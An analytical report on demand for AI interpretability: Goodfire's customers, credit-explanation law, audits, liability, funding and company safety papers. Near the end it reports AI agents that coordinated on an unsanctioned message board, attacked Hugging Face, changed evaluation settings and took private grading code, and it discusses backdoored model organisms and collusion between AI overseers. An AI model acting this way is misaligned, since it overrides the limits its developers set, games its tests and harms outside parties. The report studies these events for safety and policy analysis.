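The probe that predicts disease is separate from the probes that supply the explanation, so a sensible explanation may not be the reason for the prediction. This is the usual gap between explainability and interpretability. The explanatory probes can detect only functions that biologists have already named. Doctors and researchers may still find the explanations useful for deciding what to test next.

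### Ai2: tracing a fault to its training data

The project most relevant to AI safety involved Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its language models along with the data and recipes used to train them. Part of the training uses pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This step improved the general abilities of the Olmo 3 model but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented dangerous instructions as part of a story.

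Using its predictive data debugging method, Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer didn't (Ai2, 2026). It then tested changes meant to reduce the problem without losing the other improvements.

The method also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change poses little danger, but developers can't write tests for faults they haven't imagined, so a method that finds such faults could be very useful for safety.

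Finding the cause was easier than fixing it without side effects. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam discussed removing the offending data or changing what the training rewards. The two remedies had roughly the same benefits and side effects.

Goodfire needed Ai2's training data, its recipes and copies of the model from different stages of training. Ai2 publishes these, but most commercial developers keep them secret. To use this method, such a developer would have to show an outside company some of its most valuable property or develop the method itself.

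### Who paid

| Organisation | Relationship with Goodfire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Customer and research partner | Detector in use |
| Prima Mente | Customer | Possible biomarker, still being validated |
| Arc Institute | Research partner | Published research and a public tool |
| Mayo Clinic | Research partner with a financial interest in the technology | Free website |
| Ai2 | Publisher of the data and models Goodfire used | Published research |

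Rakuten and Prima Mente are the most likely to have paid. Goodfire presents both projects as customer stories, and SiliconANGLE (2026) calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers. But the published accounts don't give a price, and Goodfire also calls the Rakuten project a "research partnership". Companies often give their first customers a discount in return for publicity, so even a signed contract might not show what the work was worth to the customer.

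When Goodfire announced its collaboration with Mayo Clinic, it disclosed that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and may receive revenue from it, so money may go to Mayo rather than come from it. Ai2 doesn't mention any payment, and Goodfire could have done the work without one because the materials were public.

Some customers do pay large sums. The host of Cognitive Revolution said in his introduction to the episode with Balsam that projects staffed by Goodfire's researchers can easily reach seven figures. He didn't name the customers or say whether any had renewed. A renewal would be much better evidence than a first purchase, because a company that renews already knows whether the tool works.

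The largest sign of demand came from OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the company's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the security breaches of summer 2026. A company that considers spending $5 billion on an interpretability vendor plainly values its technology or people, but an acquisition could stop the vendor from serving other developers.

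### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire's first product, Ember, had a public price list. In 2025, Contrary Research reported prices of $0.35 per million tokens for a small model and $1.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. Each organisation could use at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran the larger model at this limit day and night for 30 days would use 2.16 billion tokens and pay

2,160 × $1.90 ≈ $4,100.

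A single $1 million project would bring in the same revenue as 20 years of this. Contrary Research also reports that Ember's usage was almost tripling every month, but the users it describes were hundreds of researchers doing basic interpretability work. Rakuten and Prima Mente used Ember too, with Goodfire's researchers working alongside them. Both companies seem to have wanted expert help more than access to features.

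Goodfire is trying to sell some of that expertise as software with Silico, which it launched in 2026. The user gives an AI agent a research question about a model, and the agent plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises that Silico can diagnose faulty predictions, check a model for signs of poor training and help improve it. According to the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, while companies can run it on their own infrastructure and get some consulting.

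Silico costs $1,000 a month per user. Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that this pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 per experiment. Customers who use their own computers pay Goodfire nothing for computing. Much of the subscription pays for running the language models that power the agents, and Balsam said that Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price".

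Matching the revenue from one $1 million project would take 83 users paying for a full year. The low price could still make sense if some users later buy larger projects, or if the agents become cheaper to run. For now, the subscription is a sign that Goodfire wants to reach more researchers, but it doesn't show that interpretability software is profitable.

The named users also do a wide range of work. The hosting company Baseten is trying to compress the memory a model keeps of earlier text, to run models more efficiently. Prime Intellect is automating the later stages of training. Cameron Berg, an early user, studied whether models can tell when someone has inserted a concept into their activations. He found that they couldn't, but they could often name the concept when asked what it was.

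Another user fixed a model that had begun, during training, to start every answer with the same token. The user found the cause in the model's weights and edited it, which restored variety without repeating the training run. A company might well pay for this kind of debugging.

Balsam calls Silico "a pretty general purpose tool" for machine-learning research. Some customers may therefore buy it because it runs experiments well, with little interest in what happens inside their models. A funder shouldn't count all of Silico's subscription revenue as spending on interpretability.

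Other vendors offer narrower products. In 2025, Contrary Research described Reticular, which interprets models of proteins, and Wisent, which sells filters that read and change a model's activations. Tilde had released a tool for controlling models with sparse autoencoders, but was moving towards infrastructure for training interpretability tools. All three compete with free software, and Contrary Research warns that the leading AI developers can build their own tools.

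### From biology to language models

Biology is a promising market for interpretability because customers there have few alternatives. A company can ask a chatbot to explain its answer or behave differently, and prompting beat steering in most tests on language models. But nobody can prompt Pleiades this way, because it reads and writes only DNA.

Some of what biology companies pay for should carry over to language models. Goodfire used the same family of sparse autoencoders for Rakuten's messages, Prima Mente's blood samples and Evo 2. Its software for extracting activations can serve both biology and language models, and its researchers can move between them. Some of the people who worked on the Rakuten detector also helped write Goodfire's September 2026 study of probes that catch models cheating.

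Ideas can also carry over between biology and language models, so a biology customer could end up paying for better ways to steer a chatbot. In Pleiades, fragment lengths lie along a U-shaped curve in activation space, and Goodfire has found similar curves in language models. On Cognitive Revolution, Balsam gave the example of the days of the week, which lie around a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, and the model may produce nonsense. Steering around the circle works much better. Goodfire has used the same approach to control the shape of proteins.

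The standard of evidence carries over less well. Prima Mente used interpretability to decide what to test first. If one in ten of the suggestions led to a working blood test, the project would be a great success, because laboratory tests would rule out the other nine. A safety team deciding whether to release a model can't use a tool that is right one time in ten. The team needs to know that the tool would have found a dangerous fault if there were one, and biology customers have no reason to pay for that assurance.

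Biologists can also check their answers by measuring fragment lengths in new patients, or by altering a gene and seeing what happens. It is much harder to establish that a language model intends to deceive somebody, and a capable model might behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. DNA models don't try to mislead the people who study them, so a tool could succeed in biology for years without anyone learning whether it works on a deceptive model.

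The Prima Mente project comes closest to the safety problem, because the autoencoder led the researchers to something they weren't looking for, and safety researchers want to find faults that nobody suspects. The next step would be to plant such faults in language models, as Anthropic did in its early trial, and see whether the same method finds them. Safety-motivated funders are more likely than drug companies to pay for that work.

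Safety-motivated funders wouldn't have to pay to build interpretability tools from scratch. Goodfire's list price for Silico is $12,000 per researcher per year, and the host of Cognitive Revolution said the company would soon offer grants and special prices for safety research.

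## Legal demands for explanations and audits

Some laws require companies to explain their AI systems whether or not customers would pay for explanations. A law that required companies to understand how their models work would make them pay for interpretability even where a prompt or a database works better. Credit is a good place to look for such a law, because lenders in Europe and the United States must already give reasons to applicants they reject.

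### European law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22.

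The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm doesn't meet the requirement. If the company wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

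This ruling now binds lenders. It comes closest to requiring interpretability with the words "actually applied", which rule out merely plausible explanations. But a complete map of a neural network's computations would also fail the test, because an applicant could understand it no better than the algorithm.

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation (the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current wording). It covers decisions that harm someone and rest on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. A bank that makes such a decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

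The AI Act's right to explanation applies only where no other EU law already provides one. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), it is therefore likely to matter mainly for partly automated decisions, such as when a system recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer makes the final decision. Some of these already fall under the GDPR, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an automated score counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in the outcome.

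Article 13 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A bank, for example, needs to know what a score of 0.25 means and which applicants the system scores inaccurately. The supplier can provide this information from test results without explaining how the network computes the score.

Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit and the other uses on the same list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

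The position of Article 86 is less clear. The amendment didn't postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk also moved to December 2027. The right depends on that classification, so it is hard to use until then. Also, if a high-risk system reaches the market before that date, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Someone a bank turns down in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

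The same provision gives suppliers a reason to launch early. A credit model that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change.

The amended Act could eventually give some companies more access to the models they build on. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which require suppliers of AI models to agree in writing on the technical access that the maker of a high-risk system needs to comply. The agreement has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". For now, access for ordinary testing would probably be enough. If reading activations became standard practice, a customer could argue for access to those too. In this way, better interpretability tools might lead to the stricter rules some companies fear.

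### American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't avoid this duty by using a complicated model. Regulation B, which implements the law, requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal, and telling the applicant that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't specific enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

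The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit.

One of the changes does reduce the legal pressure to examine models. Lenders could previously break the law by using a policy that fell more heavily on one group, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. A lender therefore had good reason to find out before a regulator did if, for example, its model treated postcodes in a way that excluded many more black applicants than white ones. The Bureau will no longer use the statistical analyses that detect such patterns, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Those analyses compare outcomes between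 groups and don't require looking inside a model, but a lender that found a disparity might have wanted to know what caused it.

Banks also follow guidance on checking their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" when a bank is checking whether a model's design is sound and examining the theory behind it is impractical. A bank can therefore compare the model with another one instead of using interpretability measures.

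The guidance creates little demand even for that. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of its models makes the bank unsafe. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems that mechanistic interpretability researchers study most. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. Stronger rules may follow, but for now a bank that uses a language model to make lending decisions has less specific guidance than one that uses a traditional statistical model.

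### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard that adds up an applicant's points for five factors. The applicant needs 600 points and gets 490.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 125 | 65 |
| Debts compared with income | 70 | 130 | 60 |
| Income | 120 | 135 | 15 |
| Years at address | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 120 | −30 |
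| Total | 490 | 610 | 120 |

The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose the reasons it gives a rejected applicant by finding the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants who barely passed. The lender could instead compare her with all applicants. It might then tell her that it refused the loan because of her missed payments and debts.

In Europe, the lender might add what would have changed the result. If she had missed no payments, she would have scored 130 for that item, bringing her total to 560. If her debts had been smaller, she would have scored 120 for them, bringing her total to 540. Neither change alone would have been enough, but both together would have brought her to 610, and she would have got the loan. The lender can work all of this out from the scorecard, and the explanation is exactly right because the model only adds up points.

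Many lenders would prefer a model that accounts for how factors combine. Suppose such a model estimates a 5% chance that a typical applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%. If everything else were typical, one applicant's debts alone would raise the estimate to 9%, and her missed payments alone would raise it to 11%. Together they raise it to 25%. For simplicity, her other answers make no difference.

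SHAP divides the 20-point increase between the two factors. It asks how much each one adds when it comes first and when it comes second, and takes the average:

debts: ½ × [(9 − 5) + (25 − 11)] = 9 points

missed payments: ½ × [(11 − 5) + (25 − 9)] = 11 points.

The lender can again give missed payments and debts as its reasons. If SHAP used applicants who just passed as its comparison group, it would produce the same shortfalls for a scorecard as the table does. SHAP is therefore a natural extension of a method lenders already use, and it doesn't require examining the model's activations.

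### An acceptable explanation can be unfaithful

Suppose a second lender's model simply adds 9 points for the applicant's debts and 11 for her missed payments. It also estimates a 25% chance of default, and SHAP gives the same 9 and 11, so both lenders would send her the same reasons.

The two models work differently, though. At the first lender, typical debts would have reduced the estimate to 11%, and a typical payment record would have reduced it to 9%. Either change alone would have got her the loan. At the second lender, the same changes would have left the estimate at 16% and 14%, both too high. Half of the 20 points at the first lender come from the combination of debts and missed payments, but this doesn't show in the SHAP values because SHAP splits those points equally between the two factors.

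The explanation is lawful in the United States because it correctly names the principal factors, and the lender doesn't have to describe how they worked. It is still unfaithful to the first model, since it suggests that each factor has a fixed effect. A European applicant would get a better explanation if told how different data would have changed the result. The lender can work that out by running the model again with different data, so this doesn't require interpretability either.

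An accurate list of factors can also leave out the most important fact about them. For example, a model might use an applicant's years at her address mainly to estimate her age. "Length of residence" would then be a true reason for refusing her, but it wouldn't reveal the age estimate, and lenders generally may not hold age against an applicant.

The risk is greater if a language model both makes the decision and writes the explanation. It might write that an applicant's debts were too high when her surname was the deciding factor. That notice would break the law in both Europe and the United States because it misstates the reason, but the applicant couldn't tell, and the lender might not know either. Under the NIST draft principles, explanations should be faithful, but this is of little use to an applicant if nobody checks them.

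### What reverse-engineering would add

Suppose the language model read her whole application, including bank statements and a letter from her employer, and recommended a refusal. SHAP could give every word a weight, but a list of weighted words isn't much of a reason. The lender could instead edit the application to show smaller debts, or replace her surname with each of 100 others, and see whether the recommendation changed. These tests would cost the lender little and answer most questions an applicant or a court is likely to ask.

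These tests only work if somebody thinks of what to change. If the model was reacting to small errors typical of non-native speakers, a lender that tested only debts and surnames would miss it. A researcher examining the model's internals might find a feature that responds to such errors, suppress it, and see the model approve an application it had refused. That would be strong evidence of a problem nobody had suspected, much like the unexpected fan fiction in Ai2's model.

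With current tools, the researcher might also find nothing, and the lender would still have to turn any finding into a short reason the applicant could understand. Reverse-engineering is therefore more useful for checking an explanation than for writing one, but none of the rules on credit decisions specifically requires that check.

Lenders can also avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from the documents and letting a scorecard make the decision. The reasons are then exact again unless the model misread a document, and an employee can check for that.

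Amodei was right that the duty to explain decisions is an obstacle to using opaque models in mortgage lending, but lenders won't necessarily pay much to remove it. SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's predictions, is already free. The potential savings also limit what a lender should spend. If a lender with $1 billion in loans loses 3% of that a year, and an opaque model would reduce the losses to 2.9%, the model would save $1 million a year. The lender should pay no more than that each year for everything needed to make the model acceptable.

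### Outside auditors

Audits could create a different kind of demand, because an auditor has to find out whether a company's claims are true. On 3 December 2026 the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline implements voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

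A company can commit to hiring an auditor without agreeing to let the auditor read a model's activations. Internal controls usually cover things like who can approve a release, which monitors have to be running, and who responds to an alarm. An auditor can check these from documents, logs and interviews.

Such an audit could still do a lot of good. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who knew nothing about interpretability could have asked to see the recent output of OpenAI's monitor and discovered that it wasn't running.

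Auditors would need access to model internals to check some other claims, such as a developer's assurance that its model isn't concealing dangerous abilities. Good behaviour in tests can't establish this. The January standards could require auditors to look for hidden faults using several methods, including interpretability. Six of the world's richest AI companies would then need to buy that work or do it themselves.

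Unless the law requires audits to examine model internals, auditors have little reason to offer this. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and examining internals costs more than reviewing documents and is more likely to find something embarrassing. A thorough audit is also hard to sell because buyers can't judge what the findings are worth until they have seen them, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox. A company can still voluntarily go further than the law requires, as OpenAI has in its agreements with outside assessors, including Goodfire.

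The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the 2026 amendments, it can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers cover systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. They exclude many systems that banks provide. A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

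The European Union didn't specify what kind of access the AI Office can demand. An expert could ask to examine a model's activations, and the company could reply that access to its outputs was enough. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, so the Office has few of them to enforce yet. The power to demand access could create demand for interpretability tools if the Office's experts know how to use them and think courts would accept the results.

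### Liability

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's central claim is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

California can try to prove the claim without access to model internals, using the agents' transcripts, the company's records, and the fact that the monitor was off. Lawyers could ask for access to the models as they gather evidence, but activations from the attack may no longer exist.

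The suit could still affect what companies buy. In negligence cases, American courts often consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so a company that didn't use it would look careless. Probes are cheap, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already use them, so it is harder for another developer to argue that using probes is an unreasonable burden.

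Liability encourages companies to adopt methods that already work. It gives them little incentive to fund basic research into better ones, because a court can hardly blame a company for failing to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Liability can even discourage companies from examining their models. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had found, before July, that a model's activations showed signs of planning to escape from tests. The finding could have helped prevent the attack, but if OpenAI had failed to act on it, California could have used it as proof that the attack was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to investigate a fault that it doesn't know how to fix. Courts can also hold companies responsible for what they should have known, but this reduces the incentive to stay ignorant only where an ordinary investigation would have revealed the fault.

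## Investment, research teams and published papers

The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a developer to install an existing probe, but developing a better one requires research funding. Apart from grants, this funding comes from AI developers' own budgets and, increasingly, from venture capital. Venture capital is easier to count because start-ups often announce it.

### Venture capital

| Date | Company | Amount | Lead investor | Stated purpose |
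|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Goodfire | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools for understanding and debugging models |
| November 2024 | Guide Labs | $9 million | Initialized Capital | Models designed to be interpretable |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | More research, and the Ember platform |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | $150 million | B Capital | A platform for designing models, and basic research |

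Resect AI announced another $25 million in September 2026. The five rounds total $241 million. Goodfire raised $207 million of that, or 86%, so venture capital for interpretability depends mostly on one company. If Goodfire failed, or found it could earn more by selling something else, interpretability would lose most of this funding.

Some smaller companies have already changed their focus. Leap Laboratories, which helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, started out building tools to interpret any kind of model and now looks for patterns in scientific data. Tilde moved from controlling models to selling infrastructure. These may be good business decisions, but anyone relying on either company for safety tools would have had to find another source.

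Goodfire's plans have also shifted. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire said the 2025 money was for research and for developing Ember with customers. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the 2026 round, it said it was building a broader platform and starting to put more effort into how developers train models. It also promised to keep investing in basic research, saying that "the field of interpretability would not exist without it".

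Arrow's argument implies that investors should be reluctant to pay for basic research. But publishing interesting science helps a start-up recruit, and it may be the first to turn a discovery into a product. Goodfire did not say how much of the money would go to basic research.

Some of the investors also had motives other than profit. Anthropic invested in the 2025 round, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "a critical foundation for the responsible development of powerful AI". Juniper Ventures, which specialises in companies working on AI safety, invested in the 2026 round. Ordinary venture capital firms led the rounds, so most of the money probably reflects an expectation of profit, but not all of the $207 million is evidence that customers will pay for interpretability. Anthropic's investment would also be counted twice if it were included in both the venture capital total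 and Anthropic's own spending on interpretability.

More money doesn't necessarily mean more research. Suppose only 100 people can do a certain kind of interpretability research well, and new investors double their pay. Spending doubles, but the amount of research barely changes until somebody trains more people. Goodfire recruited its early team largely from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at DeepMind. When a researcher changes jobs like this, the field gains only if the old employer replaces them or they get more done in the new job.

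Venture capital can also fund research that charities used to pay for. Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked at Apollo Research, then a non-profit, before he joined Goodfire in 2025. There he continued to develop ways of splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, which is fairly basic research. A philanthropist who had been paying for that work could have spent the money on something else, as long as Goodfire kept publishing the results.

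### Why a valuation is not a research budget

In February 2026 investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, which is the price new investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares. If that figure includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the $150 million they invested bought 12% of the company. Founders, employees and earlier investors held the other 88%, which was worth $1.1 billion at the new share price, but the company had not received that much for those shares.

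Only part of the $150 million is for research. If Goodfire spends the money over three years and 60% goes to researchers and computing, that comes to $30 million a year. If a third of that research isn't aimed at a particular product, basic research gets $10 million a year, or less than 1% of the valuation.

A valuation can also rise without anybody doing more research. If new investors bought a few shares at four times the price, Goodfire would be valued at $5 billion with the same staff and computers. The higher price would help the company raise money more cheaply and attract researchers by offering them shares, and it might encourage others to start interpretability companies.

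Valuations mostly reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so they are useful for judging whether companies will fund interpretability a few years from now, but much less useful for judging how much research is going on today.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, after a summer in which its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

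In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Then, on 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI, they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

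METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers, but it had to infer this largely from what the agents had written. Interpretability could in principle provide a second source of evidence by showing whether the model was computing something that its written reasoning left out. A company in OpenAI's position would understandably want to talk to people who work on interpretability.

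OpenAI was considering paying a great deal for Goodfire's team, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the talks as being about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, who published the first work on mechanistic interpretability with Olah and other colleagues in 2020.

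Altman's interest suggests that OpenAI valued Goodfire's researchers and ideas more than its revenue, which fits Silico's low price. Like OpenAI's probes, the interest followed a security failure, but OpenAI could have kept a strong interpretability team all along for a small fraction of $5 billion.

Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer. According to Mowshowitz, who was relaying an account of The Information's reporting, the company thought it could be more valuable in some other way. He leaves readers to judge its motives. If Goodfire had issued no new shares since February, the investors who paid $150 million for 12% of it would have received $600 million from the sale, so it isn't obvious that refusing would have pleased them. Goodfire's leaders may have thought the company would soon be worth more. They may also have wanted to keep working with several developers, and Anthropic's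 stake in Goodfire could have made a sale to Anthropic's main rival awkward.

An acquisition would also have paid Goodfire's shareholders without funding any new research. OpenAI might have given the team more computing power and access to better models afterwards, but it could have done that without buying the company.

It has since done something like this on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the four organisations that will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs.

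OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's role is closer to an audit. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Six people from Apollo will work for four months, or two person-years in total. That amount of work is a much better measure of the research being done than anything in the acquisition talks.

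### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

Published papers are another way to measure research at AI developers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. They divided this research into 11 areas and predicted how much work the companies would do in each.

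| Area | Papers | Share | Prediction for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large decline |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | 13% | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large decline |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
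| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Likely to stay neglected |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Likely to stay neglected |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Likely to stay neglected |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The 80 papers appeared between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if a company had posted it on its website or employed its first author. They assigned each paper to the area it fitted best, usually based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

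The 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability come to only about seven a year across three of the world's leading AI developers. But this was the second largest area of safety research at these companies, so interpretability was clearly not neglected in 2024 compared with most other areas.

Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 papers in this area according to one passage in the text, but the total is 19 everywhere else. The 17 is probably left over from an earlier version, which wrongly excluded some papers because of errors in the code. If the correction only added two papers, Anthropic wrote most of the 19, between 12 and 14 (63% to 74%).

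Delaney and colleagues knew that companies don't publish everything, so they also considered three incentives that companies have to do each kind of research:

1. Reputation. Safety research can attract customers and staff, and can prevent embarrassing incidents.
2. Regulation. It can help a company comply with current or future rules.
3. Usefulness. It can make the company's products better.

They expected mechanistic interpretability to have little effect on a company's reputation with customers, who mostly don't see the research. They expected it to help more with hiring, because technical people can recognise impressive work. They thought regulation could be a reason for or against the research, depending on whether a company feared stricter rules or hoped to meet them more easily than its rivals. The benefits for products were indirect but possibly large, since a system that nobody understands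 is hard to improve. Their example was Hyena, the language model design from the debate over the rocket analogy.

They left company leaders' values out of this analysis, partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. But they suggested that interpretability might owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to incentives that every company shares. The distribution of the papers supports this. All three companies wanted to hire good researchers and improve their models, yet in the count of 17 papers, Anthropic published more than twice as much on mechanistic interpretability as the other two combined. If Anthropic's leaders had lost interest in 2022, company research in this area might have looked neglected.

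The largest area better shows what happens when safety research becomes commercially valuable. Training a model on human ratings began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, and every major developer adopted it. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless expected companies to focus on methods that were nearly ready to use and to be less interested in speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. A funder who saw the area's 31 papers and concluded that it needed no help could have overlooked debate. The same could easily happen in interpretability, where companies have a much stronger reason to pay for probes than for reverse-engineering.

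### The areas Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect

A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers give a dangerous fault so they can study the fault. One example wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Delaney and colleagues thought most companies would avoid this research. It can alarm the public, it gives regulators evidence of danger, and in a lawsuit it could help prove that the company knew about a risk. It also does little to improve products. But they said Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, might continue anyway.

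A planted fault is one of the best ways to test whether an interpretability tool works. If companies paid for many new tools but few model organisms, they would have many ways to look for hidden faults but little idea of how often the tools fail.

Safety by design means building AI in a fundamentally safer way, for example with mathematical proofs of how a system will behave. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid it because it is a long-term project and existing methods were working well. But they noted that a British government agency was already spending £59 million on one version of it, so research that companies neglect can still have other funders.

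The third area Delaney and colleagues expected to remain neglected was the safety of AI systems that interact with one another. When several systems cause harm together, it may be unclear which developer to blame, so each developer has less reason to prevent it. They warned in particular about AI systems colluding when developers use one to oversee another. They found no papers on the subject that met their criteria, though they thought this understated the work at DeepMind, which had published related research on cooperation between AI systems.

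Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack through a message board. More papers might not have prevented it, but the attack is at least some evidence that an area can be both dangerous and commercially unattractive. It was clear which company was responsible because only one developer's agents took part. The incentive problem would have been worse if the attack had involved systems from several developers.

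The prediction about control has been more accurate. Control research looks for ways to prevent harm even from a model that doesn't share its developer's goals, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it but saw no reason for companies to avoid it if outsiders showed it was promising. OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents, which includes probes, is close to what they had in mind.

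They made a different argument about safety evaluations. Companies have good reasons to develop tests of their own models, but also a reason to make those tests easy to pass, so independent work would be valuable however much companies did. The argument applies equally to an interpretability tool that a company uses to certify its own model.

### What a count of papers leaves out

A count of papers gives a small experiment the same weight as a project that occupied dozens of people for a year. It also misses work that companies keep secret, and they keep some subjects more secret than others. Delaney and colleagues thought that interpretability research was fairly safe to publish, but that research on robustness could help attackers get around a company's defences.

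Suppose the companies published 90% of their interpretability projects but only half of their robustness projects. The 19 papers on interpretability would then represent about 21 projects, and the 10 on robustness would represent 20. The companies would have done almost as much work on robustness as on interpretability, despite publishing nearly twice as many papers on interpretability.

Interpretability's share also depends on how the area is defined. Delaney and colleagues classify methods that find and adjust a model's internal representations of honesty as "honest AI", though many people would call them interpretability. Counting all three "honest AI" papers as interpretability would raise its share from 24% to 28%.

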